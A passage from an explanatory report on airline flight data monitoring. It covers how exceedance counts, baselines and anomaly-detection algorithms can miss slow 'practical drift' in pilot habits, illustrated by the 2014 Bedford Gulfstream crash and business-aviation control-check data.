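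If the exceedance rate jumps on the day the event-detection software is updated, an analyst should suspect the update, because hundreds of pilots are unlikely to change their habits overnight. A sudden fall is just as suspicious. ICAO's alert lines are all above the average, so a faulty update that stopped the software from detecting an event would raise no alert and look like better flying. A matching alert line below the average would detect the fall.

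A change in the mix of routes or aircraft is harder to spot. Suppose the invented fleet makes 8,000 approaches a month to easy airports, with 10 exceedances per 10,000, and 2,000 to difficult ones, with 60 per 10,000. The airline would expect 8 exceedances a month at the easy airports and 12 at the difficult ones, or 20 in all. If it moves 1,000 flights from easy airports to difficult ones, it should expect 7 and 18, or 25 in all, although neither rate has changed. Even if crews improved enough to cut both rates by 10%, the total would still rise to 22.5.

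An airline can solve this by breaking the figures down. The FAA describes trends by phase of flight, airport and runway, and CASA notes that the software can apply different rules at different airports, for example where noise restrictions require a steeper approach. An airline can also adjust the total by applying each month's rates to the original 8,000 and 2,000 approaches. But each breakdown leaves fewer exceedances in each group, so a change takes longer to detect. At the difficult airports, with 12 exceedances a month, a 20% rise takes over eight months to reach two standard deviations.

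Seasonal weather causes a similar problem. If the fleet normally has 26 exceedances in each winter month and 14 in each summer month, the monthly average is 20, but the seasonal swing increases the standard deviation from 4.5 to about 7.5. That puts the first alert line at 27.5 and the second at 35, so a summer month in which exceedances doubled from 14 to 28 would barely cross the first. ICAO's formula doesn't adjust for seasons. The obvious correction is to compare each July with earlier Julys, which requires several years of data collected under the same definitions.

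### Comparing airlines with each other

Another way to allow for the weather is to compare an airline with others that flew in the same conditions. The Kenyan authority recommends that similar organisations agree on common indicators for this purpose. They also have to use the same thresholds.

Luck also strongly affects rankings of small operators. The business-jet program had only 24 aircraft at the end of 2008, of several types, averaging about 276 flights each. An operator with one such aircraft and a true rate of 5 exceedances per 100 flights would expect about 14 a year, with a standard deviation of nearly 4, so it could easily look much better or worse than its peers by chance. The Flight Safety Foundation's report has an appendix on error bars, which show how uncertain each rate is.

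It also covers comparing an operator with the group's average and with the range within one standard deviation of that average. If the operators' rates follow a bell curve, about one in six will be above that range, however safe or dangerous the group is.

Peer comparison has a more basic weakness when the aim is to detect drift. It removes whatever the airlines have in common, which includes the weather but also any bad habit they are all picking up. Suppose the average for a group of airlines rises from 20 to 30 exceedances per 10,000 flights over several years. An airline that went from 20 to 28 would be able to report that it was better than average, even though its own rate had risen by 40%. To guard against this, the group has to plot its own average against a fixed year. (What the published trends show is a separate question and comes later.)

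### The moving baseline

An airline can also be misled by comparing its exceedance rate with its own past rate. Teo and the Tanzanian authority both describe alert levels that are based on the previous period's average and reset every year or every two years. If the rate has risen gradually, the reset makes the higher rate the new baseline.

Suppose the invented fleet's exceedances rise by 8% a year while the number of flights stays the same. The rate then doubles in nine years. The table compares each year's total with the previous year's and with the original 240.

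| Year | Exceedances | Standard deviations above the previous year | Standard deviations above year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | – | – |
| 1 | 259 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 280 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 302 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 381 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| 9 | 480 | 1.7 | 15.5 |

No year's rate differs from the previous year's by as much as two standard deviations, but by the second year the rate is already at least two standard deviations from the fixed baseline. This is the same problem as with the percentile threshold that moves with the fleet, except that here the threshold for each flight stays fixed and the number of crossings the airline treats as normal moves. In the same guidance, the Tanzanian authority warns about practical drift and offers indicators, targets and alerts as a way to control it, but alerts with a baseline that resets every year are poorly suited to that purpose.

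One reason to update a baseline is that, after ten years, the fleet, the airports and the software may have changed too much for the original figure to be much use as a comparison. An airline can keep both the original baseline and a recent one, using the recent one to catch sudden changes and the original to catch slow ones.

Targets offer some protection too. In Teo's example, the target is an average rate 5% below the previous year's, so a fleet that got 8% worse every year would usually miss it, and a long run of misses ought to raise concern. A single year's result means much less. In the invented fleet, a 5% improvement is 12 fewer exceedances a year, while the difference between two ordinary years has a standard deviation of about 22. An airline that hadn't improved at all would still meet the target about three years in ten. ICAO's manual also has a better example, in which a target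 of halving runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) by 2022 is measured against a fixed 2018 figure. The interim targets of 78, 64 and 55 per million movements are all reductions from the original 100, so one bad year doesn't make the next target easier.

### Weighting by severity

A plain count doesn't show how serious each exceedance was, so some programs use a severity index. They give each exceedance a score, such as 1 for a mild one and 5 for a serious one, then add up the scores and usually divide by the number of flights.

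An index of this kind can show changes that a count would miss. *Analysis of safety resilience in flight operations during COVID-19 disruptions* (2023) examined 4,761 exceedances from 123,140 flights by an international airline between June 2019 and May 2021, or about 387 per 10,000 flights. The pandemic had cut flying by about 70%, raising fears that pilots would lose their skills. Severity scores rose when the pandemic began, but the increase did not continue into the last of the study's three stages. The researchers took this as a sign of resilience in the pilots and the airline's safety management system. However, routes, traffic and crew schedules changed at the same time as pilots were getting less practice, so the rise in severity alone doesn't show that their skills had declined.

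The severity weights in an exceedance index are a matter of judgement, and they can determine whether the index rises or falls. Suppose an airline has 200 mild exceedances and 10 serious ones in one year, then 150 mild and 16 serious the next. If a mild exceedance scores 1 and a serious one scores 5, the index falls from 250 to 230. If a serious one scores 10 instead, the index rises from 300 to 310. There are too few accidents to work out which weight is right.

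An index can also take longer than a count to show a general rise. If a fleet expects 15 mild exceedances and one serious one a month, and the serious one counts as 5, its average monthly score is 20. The standard deviation is about 6.3, compared with 4.5 for 20 equal exceedances, because each serious event adds five points. If both kinds became 20% more common, the accumulated excess would take ten months to reach two standard deviations, compared with five months for 20 equal exceedances.

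A single index can hide serious events among mild ones, or a worsening problem when an unrelated one improves. Ten fewer mild speed exceedances could cancel out two additional serious bank-angle exceedances. Some programs report the average severity of exceedances, which can fall just because there are more mild ones. Counting each event type and severity separately avoids both problems. The 2009 business-jet report does this by listing "caution" and "warning" events in separate columns for each type of event.

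Like a count of exceedances, a severity index ignores flights that stayed just inside every limit. Dillman, Wilt and colleagues (2015), in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA)*, discuss measuring instead how close each approach came to an ideal one. The airline would first have to decide what an ideal approach looks like and how much each deviation from it matters.

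## What do fixed thresholds miss, and can anomaly detection find it?

Exceedance software looks for problems that an analyst has already defined, so it misses dangers nobody has thought of. It can also miss a flight that comes close to several limits without seriously breaking any of them. Researchers have tried to fill both gaps with anomaly detection software, which learns from the recordings what most flights look like and flags the ones that don't fit.

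*Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data* (Das, Li and colleagues, 2012) describes a landing approach that fixed thresholds did not single out. The aircraft met the glide path from below, flying more slowly than most. The pilot added power, kept it high until three nautical miles from touchdown, and ended up too fast. An expert who reviewed the recording thought the crew might have misjudged the aircraft's energy, meaning its combined height and speed, and should ideally have abandoned the landing. On a shorter runway, the same approach could have ended in an overrun. The airline's software logged five exceedances, all of the mildest of three grades. But 74% of the flights in the study had at least one exceedance that mild, so these gave nobody a reason to look at the flight.

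### Turning a flight into a point

*Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data* (Li, 2013) explains ClusterAD, a method that compares whole takeoffs or approaches instead of single readings.

The software first lines the flights up. For a takeoff, it takes readings at fixed times after the crew applies takeoff power. For an approach, it takes readings at fixed distances back from touchdown, because approach procedures usually depend on distance or height. It can't line up the cruise this way because there is no single moment to measure from.

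It then puts all the readings from a flight into one list, called a vector. With 100 parameters and 100 readings of each, the list has 10,000 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 10,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The distance between flights a and b is √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …), so flights with similar readings are close together.

A large airline operates about 1,000 flights a day, far too few to form visible groups in so many dimensions. Li therefore uses principal component analysis, which replaces the original numbers with combinations of them, ranked by how much of the variation between flights each one captures. Li keeps enough of the top combinations to capture 90% of the variation. In an early test on Boeing 777s, this reduced each takeoff from 6,188 numbers to 77.

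Finally, an algorithm called DBSCAN finds clusters of similar flights. It starts a cluster wherever a minimum number of flights lie within a set radius of a point, and extends the cluster through neighbouring flights for as long as they stay that densely packed. A flight that belongs to no cluster is an outlier. DBSCAN can find several clusters, which is useful because an airline has several normal ways of flying.

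Here is an invented example with only two readings per flight.

| Flight | Knots above Vref, 3 miles out | Knots above Vref, 1 mile out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 |
| B | 14 | 5 |
| C | 16 | 5 |
| D | 15 | 4 |
| E | 15 | 6 |
| F | 5 | 15 |

With a radius of 2 knots and a minimum of five flights, A to E form a cluster. Flight F is over 13 knots from its nearest neighbour, so it is an outlier. Neither reading is above Vref + 20, and 15 knots above Vref is ordinary three miles out. F stands out because it sped up while the others slowed down.

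The number of outliers depends heavily on the radius, which Li adjusts until the software flags the share of flights the user wants, such as 1%. An airline that readjusts the radius every month will always get about 1%, so the figure can't show a trend.

The original method also has to reprocess all the old flights whenever new ones arrive. *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by describing each cluster as a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread. The software calculates how likely each new flight is under the existing clusters and flags it if the likelihood is below a cut-off. It then updates the clusters and checks whether the accumulated outliers have formed a new one.

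Zhao and colleagues tested their anomaly-detection software on the takeoffs of 10,674 Boeing 777 flights from one airline, none of which had an accident or incident. With the cut-off set to flag about 0.1% of flights, the software flagged 14. Five were high-energy takeoffs, in which the crew used a lot of power for a fairly light aircraft, and two were the reverse. Three had odd angle-of-attack readings that may have come from a faulty sensor or recording. The rest involved unusual flap settings or a late start to the takeoff phase. They say safety experts would still need to judge whether such flights were risky.

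### Switches and sequences

ClusterAD can detect that a switch was on when it is usually off, but it is not sensitive to the order in which a crew moved several switches. Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection, or MKAD, which NASA researchers developed, compares the order directly. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two things are. MKAD uses one kernel for switches and another for continuous readings such as airspeed, and usually gives them equal weight:

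similarity = ½ × switch similarity + ½ × similarity of continuous readings

For the switches, MKAD finds the longest series of actions that both flights contain in the same order, though not necessarily back to back. It divides the length of that series by the square root of the product of the two flights' action counts. If one crew's actions were A, B, C, D and another's were A, C, B, D, the longest shared series would have three actions, such as A, B, D, and the score would be 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75. For the continuous readings, MKAD simplifies each curve into a row of letters and measures how far apart the rows are. It then draws a boundary around most of the flights and ranks those outside by their distance from it.

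Das and colleagues ran ClusterAD, MKAD and the airline's exceedance software on the same 25,519 approaches to one European airport, all by the same aircraft type. The exceedance software found 729 flights with at least one exceedance of the most serious grade. The table compares how many of these flights ClusterAD and MKAD found with how many they would have found by flagging the same number of flights at random.

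| Share flagged | Found by ClusterAD | Expected by chance | Found by MKAD | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 3% | 93 | 22 | 31 | 20 |
| 5% | 143 | 36 | 53 | 34 |
| 10% | 220 | 73 | 86 | 71 |

ClusterAD does much better than chance, but even when it flags a tenth of all flights, it misses 70% of the flights with a serious exceedance. MKAD is barely better than chance at that setting. An airline therefore couldn't drop its thresholds and rely on either method, though this isn't necessarily a failure, since the methods are meant to find what the thresholds miss. At the 1% setting, ClusterAD flagged 277 flights and MKAD flagged 203, but they had only 33 in common.

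MKAD found a flight in which the crew let the aircraft land itself in fog, with visibility of a tenth of a mile and only one autopilot engaged. The procedure requires two, so that the landing can continue if one fails. Only two of the 568 automatic landings in the data used a single autopilot. The airline's software flagged this flight for low speed at touchdown and a questionable flap setting, but it didn't check for a missing autopilot.

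Both methods missed a landing in which the nose came up so quickly that the tail might have struck the runway. The researchers had left pitch rate out of the data, so neither method could use it. Anomaly detection doesn't need a list of dangers, but somebody still has to choose the parameters. Both methods also tend to miss a brief deviation in one or two readings on an otherwise ordinary approach, which a threshold catches well.

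Melnyk, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems*, follow each flight from one second to the next instead. Their model assumes that the aircraft is always in one of five hidden phases, such as a steady descent. Within a phase, each second's readings depend on the previous second's:

new readings = A × old readings + noise

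Here A is a matrix, a table of numbers that the software estimates separately for each phase. The positions of 18 switches affect which phase is likely to come next. "Semi-Markov" means the model also learns how long each combination of switches usually lasts.

Every second, the software estimates the probability of each phase before and after it receives new readings. It measures the disagreement between the two estimates as the sum of p × log(p/q) over the phases, where p is the earlier probability and q the later one. In a simplified case with two phases, if the probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 88% and 12%, the disagreement is about 0.002. If they change to 10% and 90%, it is about 1.8. A flight's score depends on how much this number varies, so a few large disagreements are enough to put the flight near the top of the list.

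Melnyk and colleagues applied the new model to 20,000 flights and had experts check the 100 with the highest scores. The paper lists 49 events in those 100 flights, including 19 go-arounds, 11 cases of unusual switch changes and 5 fast approaches, compared with 38 events in MKAD's top 100. At least 51 of the new model's top 100 flights therefore had none of the listed events. The model also left 42 of the 61 go-arounds in the full set outside its top 100, although an airline could find go-arounds with a simple rule. The switch changes were probably the more useful finds, because the two methods found different ones. The new model was better at finding changes that lasted a few seconds, while MKAD found several flights on which the flight director, a display that guides the pilot, was off for over two minutes of the approach.

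### Working backward from an exceedance

Precursor mining starts with an exceedance that the airline has already defined and looks for the point at which it became likely. Otherwise, experts usually study each flight by hand. *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (Janakiraman, 2017) gives the example of an airline with 280 aircraft that makes about 1,000 flights a day and flags about 900 exceedances in the two more serious grades. In this work, "precursor" means any earlier event that correlates with the exceedance, which is a looser sense than usual.

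The airline knows which flights had an exceedance, but nobody has marked when things started to go wrong. Janakiraman trains a neural network to give every moment of a flight a probability of trouble, based on everything recorded up to then. The flight's score is the highest of these probabilities. Training pushes that score toward zero for flights without an exceedance, so every moment has to score low, and toward one for flights with an exceedance, so at least one moment has to score high. Over many flights, the network learns which moments to score highly.

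The test used about 500 flights that were too fast around 1,000 feet, and normal flights for comparison. The network received about 60 parameters from the last 25 nautical miles of each flight. These excluded airspeed and closely related readings, which would have shown directly which flights were too fast. On flights held back from training, the network achieved an AUC of 0.98. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen flight with the problem above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

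The most informative precursor was late flaps. About 85% of normal flights were at their final flap setting one nautical mile before the 1,000-foot point, compared with 12% of the fast flights. Janakiraman does not claim that late flaps caused the high speed, so the finding doesn't show that setting flaps earlier would prevent it. In one case, the target speed had been set too high about ten miles out, and the crew may have delayed the flaps because the aircraft was already too fast.

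In one false alarm, the crew had the same problem with the target speed but corrected it in time, so the warning was arguably useful. In another, the flaps were late but the speed stayed normal, and the model was wrong. Precursor mining can help an airline understand an exceedance, but it can't discover a new kind of danger because it needs a defined exceedance to start from.

### Unusual flights and busy reviewers

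An unusual flight may be safe. In the European comparison, visual landings made up 12% of all flights but 57% of those that MKAD flagged at its 10% setting. Some may have been flown badly (GAO's airline also had more exceedances on visual approaches), but many were probably flagged because most crews at that airport used the instrument landing system. One flight that both ClusterAD and MKAD ranked as highly abnormal had no exceedances. It had landed in very strong wind, which explained much of its odd speed and rudder movement, but neither method used wind as a parameter.

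Sometimes an aircraft's own data can't explain an anomaly. Olive and Bieber (2019), in *Quantitative Assessments of Runway Excursion Precursors using Mode S data*, used the signals that aircraft broadcast to look for unusual ground tracks among 1,398 approaches to Toulouse. One aircraft had lined up with the left runway and then moved across to the right one. Signals from other traffic suggested that it moved because a departing aircraft had just begun its takeoff and landing on the right runway meant a much shorter taxi to the terminal. An analyst with only the landing aircraft's recording might have suspected a mistake. A late change of runway is still worth counting, since it can contribute to an unstable approach.

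Flights like these take time to investigate because an outlier may be unusual in several small ways at once, whereas an exceedance has a name, such as "high speed at 500 feet". Li built charts to help reviewers see what made a flight unusual. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an airline could set the share of flights flagged as outliers according to how many its staff can review in a month. That is practical, but what counts as abnormal then depends partly on the size of the safety office.

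A high accuracy score doesn't remove this burden, because serious problems are rare. An airline might have 10,000 flights a month, 1% of which have a problem worth finding. If the software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others, reviewers get 95 real cases and 495 false alarms. Checking them all at half an hour each would take 295 hours a month.

There is little public evidence that airlines rely on these methods for routine monitoring, though airlines rarely publish the details of their programs. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues still described rule-based exceedance detection as the airlines' current method. Janakiraman wrote that the precursor model needed further work before deployment. City University of Hong Kong promotes ClusterAD on its technology-transfer site, but this doesn't show that any airline has adopted it. More recently, researchers worked with a European leisure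 airline to test another clustering technique on changes in headwind near the runway at Tenerife South. Oman's 2026 checklist for airlines still covers thresholds.

It may be most sensible to combine methods. *A Survey of Flight Anomaly Detection Methods* concludes that each method misses some significant anomalies when used alone, and Das and colleagues recommend using methods together to draw on their different strengths.

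### When everyone drifts together

Anomaly detection has a more basic weakness for catching slow change. It learns what is normal from what crews do, so a bad habit stops being an anomaly once enough crews share it. Das and colleagues give the example of pilots who hold the nose up too long after the main wheels touch down. This risks slamming the nosewheel onto the runway, but it is fairly common, so the software might not flag it.

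Melnyk and colleagues tested the effect by replacing a growing share of normal simulated flights with anomalous ones. When 5% to 15% of the flights were anomalous, the AUC was between 0.9 and 0.7. It kept falling as the share rose, and once half the flights were anomalous, the software began to flag the normal ones instead. In a real case, the pilots whose business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, in 2014 had habitually skipped the flight control check. A model trained only on their flights would have treated a skipped check as normal.

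Regular retraining makes this worse. Approach speeds at the invented airline average Vref + 8 knots at 500 feet, with a standard deviation of 3 knots. Suppose the average rises by 1 knot a year, and the software flags any flight more than three standard deviations above the average. The table compares a model the airline retrains on each year's flights, a model it trains only once, and a fixed threshold of Vref + 20 knots.

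| Year | Average above Vref | Flagged by retrained model | Flagged by original model | Above Vref + 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 knots | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 9 knots | 0.13% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 11 knots | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 13 knots | 0.13% | 9% | 1% |

As crews change how they fly, the retrained model's baseline shifts with them, just as a percentile limit does when the airline recalculates it every year. A flight at Vref + 18 is an outlier in year 0 but unremarkable by year 5.

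The incremental version of ClusterAD adapts more gradually. It moves a cluster's centre towards the new flights' average in proportion to their share of the enlarged cluster, so if a cluster of 9,000 flights gains 1,000 that average 3 knots faster, its centre moves by 0.3 knots. The software can also turn a group of outliers into a new cluster. Zhao and colleagues tested this by holding back almost all the flights in one cluster and feeding them in later. The software recognised the new group, a harmless set of heavier aircraft taking off with more power. A bad habit that spread through the fleet could become a cluster in the same way, and flights that showed it would then no longer be outliers.

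The data may already have contained such a habit. When an airline expert looked at the three clusters of supposedly normal takeoffs, two showed signs of double rotation, where the nose comes up in two movements instead of one. These takeoffs would not have appeared on an outlier list, because the software had learned the pattern as normal. The expert found it by comparing the clusters with how a takeoff should look.

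As with exceedance baselines, an airline can keep an old model alongside an up-to-date one. With the incremental method, this takes fairly little storage because the airline can keep the old clusters without all the raw recordings. If a cluster has moved between the two models, someone who knows how the aircraft should be flown still has to decide whether the crews are following a new procedure or have picked up a bad habit.

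## Does monitoring catch drift and prevent accidents?

The case for flight data monitoring depends on three claims: drift leaves traces in the recordings, someone notices them, and noticing them prevents accidents. The evidence is good for the first claim and mixed for the second, but there is very little direct evidence on the third.

### The crash at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet failed to lift off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts. It left the runway at about 150 knots, broke through the airport fence and stopped in a ravine, where it burned. All seven people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives the fullest account in its report *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

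The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still on a parked aircraft so that wind can't damage them. The crew should release it before starting the engines, then move every control through its full range to confirm that it is free. That check would have revealed that the lock was still on. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the eleven minutes or so between the passengers boarding and the jet reaching the runway.

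The crew had further chances on the runway. With the lock on, an interlock should have stopped the throttles at 6 degrees of travel, too little for the jet to gain much speed. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the interlock allowed three to four times as much. The captain felt the throttles stop short but engaged the autothrottle, which added some power, and the jet kept accelerating. Between 60 and 80 knots, the airflow should have moved the elevators and the control column, but neither pilot noticed that they hadn't moved. When the captain tried to raise the nose, he called out that the lock was on. The crew could still have stopped on the pavement by cutting power and braking within about 11 seconds. They braked after about 10 seconds but took four more to cut the power.

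The jet's quick access recorder held 303 hours of data from 176 takeoffs over nine months, all by the same two pilots. The NTSB found that they did complete control checks before only two of these takeoffs and partial checks, covering one or two of the three sets of controls, before 16. It calculated that they had skipped a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

According to the takeoff numbers in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015), eight of the 18 checks, including both complete ones, came in the first 14 takeoffs. The other 162 takeoffs had ten, all partial. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain several years earlier remembered him doing a complete check before every flight. This looks like practical drift that a recorder can measure. However, both pilots took refresher training in September 2013, within three weeks of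 the first recorded flight, so the early checks may partly reflect that training.

The NTSB thought drift had probably played a role, and that small operators might be more prone to it. Pilots at a large airline keep flying with new colleagues, which makes private habits harder to form. The Bedford pilots had flown together on all of the jet's flights that year, so their habits could drift together.

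The company had no flight data monitoring program, so nobody was reviewing the recordings, and it had no other way to detect the skipped checks. The chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure crews followed procedures, was one of the two pilots. Outside auditors had approved the company's safety management system in 2010 and 2012, but they had no flights to observe on the second visit. The company's own risk-scoring method would have rated the accident flight as low risk.

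A National Business Aviation Association article (NBAA, 2020) says the manufacturer's monitoring program revealed the skipped checks. But the accident report, which is the better source, attributes the finding to the NTSB's own review after the crash.

A monitoring program would have flagged this crew almost immediately if its event definitions had included control checks, because the first two takeoffs had only partial checks and the fifth had none. But the company had two regular pilots, so the results might have gone to the chief pilot, who was part of the crew and already knew what he did before takeoff.

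### Skipped checks across business aviation

The NTSB wanted to know whether the Bedford crew was unusual, but it found no data on how often business crews skipped the check. At least some of the raw data existed, because the shared business-jet program had been collecting recordings since 2006. At the NTSB's request, NBAA and several monitoring groups analysed 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. NBAA published the results in *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff*.

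| Control check before takeoff | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 118,375 | 82.34% |
| Partial | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| None | 2,923 | 2.03% |

Crews took off without a complete flight-control check on 17.66% of flights. The study doesn't explain why, because it used de-identified recordings of how far the controls moved and no accounts from the pilots. Some pilots may have decided the check was pointless, while others may have been distracted or in a hurry.

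The partial checks are especially hard to interpret. The analysts set a minimum movement for each control, allowing for sensor error and differences in how mechanics had adjusted the aircraft. A pilot who pushed a rudder pedal most of the way could still fall short of that minimum. Manufacturers also describe the check differently, and the project team recommended clearer instructions.

It is also unclear how many pilots were responsible. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) attributes the lapses in its subheading to nearly a fifth of business aviation pilots, who "habitually neglected" the checks, but the study counted flights, not pilots. A rate of 17.66% could mean that every crew skipped a complete check about one time in six, or that about one crew in six never did one. The first would suggest an industry-wide problem with the procedure or training, and the second would suggest a smaller group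 of crews like the one at Bedford.

The monthly figure ranged from 13.35% to 21.99% but showed no lasting rise or fall. It averaged 17.66% up to the final accident report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. The share of flights with no check at all did fall, from an average of 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% after the preliminary report. NBAA suggests that crews may have been reacting to the news. However, the earlier average includes an unusually high 6.29% in January 2013, which makes the fall look larger. By December 2015 the share was back to about 2%.

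These recordings show widespread departures from a written procedure, but they are not evidence of drift, because the figures stayed fairly steady over the three years. Individual operators could have been getting better or worse without changing the average. The sample may also have been better than the industry as a whole, since only about 1% of business aircraft operators had monitoring programs, and those who volunteer for one are probably more careful than most.

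### What changed when operators looked

*C-FOQA Data Show Continued Improvement* (Darby, 2013) reports trends in the shared business-jet program from 2006 to 2011. The rate of "flight operations" exceedances, which include steep banks and altitude deviations, had been improving since 2007 and was below 10 per 100 flights in both 2010 and 2011. Unstable approaches showed no clear trend for five years, then fell in 2011 to their lowest rate of the period. That drop could be the start of an improvement or just chance.

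The program also found a habit that many crews seemed to share. The most common flight operations exceedance in 2011 was an alert that the aircraft was below the glide path, which occurred nearly twice as often as the next. Analysts found that most of these crews dipped below the path just before the runway. On average, aircraft crossed the start of the runway at 36.1 feet, against a target of 50. The published figures don't show whether the habit developed gradually.

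The improving rates are hard to interpret because the program's membership changed. It grew from 24 aircraft at the end of 2008 to 73 in 2011, and about a third of all the flights it had collected were from 2011 alone. Its analysts say that exceedances of flap speed limits usually fall markedly after an operator's first two years. If new members generally start with higher rates, they would have raised the average, and longer-standing members would have improved more than the published trend suggests. If new members started with lower rates, some of the improvement came from their joining. Tracking the same operators from year to year would help separate their improvement from the effect of new members.

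Noticing a problem doesn't necessarily fix it. Darby was concerned that crews were still not going around after unstable approaches. The NTSB cites data from airline monitoring programs showing that crews continued 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, contrary to most airlines' policies.

The evidence about what feedback can do is better. Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester (2012), in *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs*, tested whether exceedance rates fell after pilots at an FAA office received feedback. The office operates its own aircraft and employs about 180 pilots. Every quarter, it sent them a bulletin about exceedances that had become more frequent, explaining the risk and suggesting how to avoid it. The office didn't name or punish anyone.

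They used 53 months of data from the office's Learjet 60s, covering 5,194 flights between July 2006 and November 2010. Out of about 53 exceedance types, they chose two that were common and whose definitions had stayed the same: a high descent rate between 400 and 1,200 feet above the ground, and excessive speed below 10,000 feet. They then ran an interrupted time-series analysis, which estimates the pattern a series already follows and tests whether an intervention changes it. In simplified form:

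monthly rate = rate expected from the earlier pattern + β × step + noise

The step is 0 before a bulletin and 1 in every month after it. A negative β therefore means the rate fell and stayed below what the earlier pattern would predict. The researchers estimated a separate β for each bulletin that mentioned the exceedance.

| Exceedance | Bulletins tested | Followed by a significant fall | Followed by a significant rise |
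|---|---|---|---|
| High descent rate | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| High speed below 10,000 feet | 9 | 2 | 0 |

One of the seven falls is only borderline significant. If bulletins had no effect, 20 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one significant result on average, and it would be as likely to be a rise as a fall. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce seven falls and no rises, provided the model is right.

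But the study had no comparison fleet, which matters because the office sent bulletins about rates that had recently risen, and an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nobody does anything. The statistical model accounts for some of the correlation between consecutive months, but a similar fleet that received no bulletins would have been a much stronger test. The first bulletin, which has the largest estimated effect for both exceedances, also came out after only two months of data, which is a very short baseline.

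Both rates also declined steadily over the whole period. The model removes that trend before testing the bulletins, so it can't show what caused the decline. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring alone or a natural progression over time could produce such a trend. They also warn that other exceedances may not respond to a bulletin and may need simulator or classroom training. Because they kept the monthly rates confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the reductions mattered in practice.

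Even so, the study is reasonable evidence that pilots can improve on a specific measure when told about it. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the bulletins addressed rises from one quarter to the next. A habit that developed over five years might never have produced a quarterly rise large enough to mention.

### Why accident counts cannot settle it

Neither the bulletin study nor the business-jet trends measure accidents. In 1993 the Flight Safety Foundation called monitoring programs one of the most powerful safety tools available. The NTSB has continued to recommend them, for instance in *Departure From Controlled Flight* (2019), its report on a Learjet that crashed at Teterboro, New Jersey, in 2017. These are informed judgements, often based on cases where monitoring might have helped, but they don't measure how many accidents it prevents.

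Direct measurement is difficult because even a long accident-free record proves little. If each flight has a probability p of an accident, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

A record of n flights with no accidents still allows an accident rate of about 3 in n. The Bedford crew had taken off safely 173 times without a complete check, but that record could not rule out an accident rate of 3 in 173, or about 1 in 58. That rate is far too high for passenger flights, so the safe takeoffs were not good evidence that the crew didn't need a complete check.

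The same calculation works for flight hours. At the 2003 US rate of 0.313 accidents per 100,000 hours, an airline would need about 960,000 accident-free hours to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than average. An airline that flew 100,000 hours a year would have to go nearly ten years without an accident, and an exactly average airline would have only a 5% chance of doing so.

A trial comparing airlines with and without monitoring would have to be enormous. Suppose monitoring halved the accident rate, and each group flew enough hours for 20 accidents to be expected without it. That is 6.4 million hours per group, or 64 such airlines flying for a year. The expected number of accidents in the monitored group would be 10 instead of 20. The standard deviation of the difference would be √(20 + 10), or about 5.5, so the expected difference would be less than two standard deviations.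 If monitoring cut accidents by 10%, each group would need about 240 million hours for the expected difference to reach two standard deviations. A trial that counted only fatal crashes would need even more hours, because they are rarer.

A clean trial is also no longer possible where monitoring is mandatory. Monitoring is still voluntary for US airlines, but those that chose it differ from those that didn't. Lowe and colleagues cite a 2010 GAO report that found that airlines with approved programs operated most scheduled flights, while only 17% of smaller carriers had one. Comparing airlines with and without monitoring would therefore largely mean comparing big airlines with small ones.

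Comparing accident rates before and after monitoring has a different problem, which is that much else changed too. As monitoring spread, airlines also bought newer aircraft, fitted better terrain warning systems, improved their simulators, trained crews to work together and set up programs for staff to report mistakes. These changes probably reduced accidents too, so we can't tell from the overall rate how much of the improvement came from monitoring.

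The response to Bedford is a small example. Gulfstream wrote to operators twice about the gust lock and control checks and began redesigning the interlock. The NTSB called for changes to the audits, and the business aviation association publicised the skipped checks and urged operators to start monitoring. If no G-IV attempts a takeoff with its controls locked again, the new interlock alone could explain it.

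### Do small events and disasters share causes?

Accidents can't settle whether monitoring works, so much depends on whether exceedances are precursors to them. The idea that small mishaps and disasters share causes is older than flight data monitoring. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle and assume that fewer small events at the bottom will mean fewer disasters at the top.

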